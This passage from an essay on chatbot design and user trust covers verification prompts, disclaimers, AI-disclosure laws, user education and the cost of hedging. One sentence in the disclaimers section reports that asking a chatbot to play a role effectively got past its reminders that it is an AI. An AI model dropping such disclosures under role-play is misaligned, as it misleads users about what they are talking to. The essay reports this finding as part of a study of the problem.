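Designers can also force people to slow down. Ibrahim and colleagues list extra clicks as a possible remedy but don't measure their effect. Liao and Sundar's compulsory verification button lowered people's belief in false health advice. But a required check helps only if it leads people to good evidence. *The Decision to Verify* cites five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

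Checking also takes time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw an impersonal hedge spent about 23 seconds (a fifth) longer on the question. That is a reasonable delay for a medical question. But *The Decision to Verify* cites an estimate that 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking, and users are unlikely to tolerate a compulsory check on nearly every sentence. A designer therefore has to choose where to interrupt, which requires some idea of where the system is likely to be wrong.

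Replacing the empty text box with controls for particular tasks would avoid some of this difficulty. To show people what a system is for, So and colleagues suggest using buttons, prompts and uploads. A pharmacy, for example, could offer a form with fields for a drug, an age and a weight. The developer could test the system thoroughly on those combinations and leave out the ones it handles badly, so customers wouldn't have to discover its weak points themselves. The drawback is that a customer with an unusual question gets no help, even if the model could have answered it. Researchers still need to test whether people would accept fewer wrong answers from such a form.

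### Disclaimers, lessons and laws

The easiest remedy is to add a line of small print saying that AI can make mistakes. Like the warning on Excel's COPILOT function, this line appears with every answer, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong. Companies can sometimes do better by removing a misleading cue, as Google did with Chrome's padlock and Tesla did with the name "Autopilot" in California.

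Human-like language elsewhere in a conversation also works against disclaimers. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) found that chatbots explicitly remind users they are talking to an AI, but use human-like language throughout their responses. Asking a chatbot to play a role was particularly effective at getting past the reminders.

Several governments now require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires this unless it is already obvious, and the duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. California's companion-chatbot law, in effect since January 2026, requires a clear notice wherever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human. In December 2025, China's internet regulator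 published draft rules on human-like AI that would require similar notices and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

Notices that say a system is an AI can keep people from mistaking it for a human, but they are much less likely to correct people's beliefs about what it can do. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told all 1,100 participants in their first study that they were talking to a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human. Even so, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 90% rated it as at least somewhat intelligent. People who used AI more often were no less likely to find it human-like. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* compares this to seeing a face in a cloud, which people still do when they know it is a cloud.

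People can also misjudge a system they know is a machine. Those who expected ChatGPT to find easy mathematics problems easy knew it was an AI, as did those who wrongly predicted how GPT‑4o would share money. In the trivia experiment, people expected an AI to beat their own score by more than another person would. A label saying "You are talking to an AI" might therefore make some users trust the answers more.

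Education could in principle do more than a label. In *The Decision to Verify*, people with greater chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, though they may have differed from other participants in many other ways. The content of the lessons probably matters a great deal. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a score of 85% on a standard benchmark means little to ordinary users. They suggest reports that describe how a model is likely to behave and correct the mistakes people make when they generalize from one task to another. Such reports would need frequent updates.

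*I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 essay from 4TU.Ethics, argues that education often aims at the wrong target because the problem is what people want, not what they know. This is most plausible for harmful attachment to chatbots, which is the essay's subject. But desire can affect factual judgements too, since people are less likely to check an answer that confirms what they already believe. A man who hopes his chest pain is indigestion may not check a chatbot's answer that it is, even if he understands language models well.

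### Would safer designs drive people away?

A design can bring trust closer to a system's ability among people who keep using it and still do harm by making others leave. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called its answers "very non-committal". Suppose 100 people each ask an assistant 100 questions, and it is right 90% of the time. If hedges reduce acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points but drive away five users, the 95 who stay accept about 140 fewer wrong answers in total, while the five who leave miss up to 450 right ones. The hedges could still be worthwhile if the wrong answers were dangerous, or if the people who left found good answers elsewhere.

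*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) warns that human-like design may encourage over-reliance, but also points to its benefits in virtual healthcare and in making legal help accessible. People who are embarrassed by a symptom or can't afford a lawyer may lose the most if a chatbot becomes unpleasant to use.

So and colleagues reply that friction is sometimes worth having, especially when a conversation is pushing someone towards harm. They add that the popularity of "clanker" as an insult for AI suggests users are already uneasy about it. This unease is a reason to offer alternatives, but it doesn't show that people would choose a chatbot that claps at them.

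The experiments suggest that much of the lost appeal may be avoidable. Impersonal hedges did not reduce people's willingness to use the system, although they did less to stop people from accepting wrong answers. The chatbot in that experiment expressed doubt about a random half of its answers. A chatbot that hedged rarely, and usually with good reason, might annoy people much less. The preference data also suggest that most users wouldn't miss the pleasantries, except perhaps in the greeting.

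A chatbot could therefore give a tenant who has received an eviction notice a friendly welcome and a plain explanation of the letter. It could say "I'm not sure" only about the deadline for her response, and put a link to the court's page beside it.
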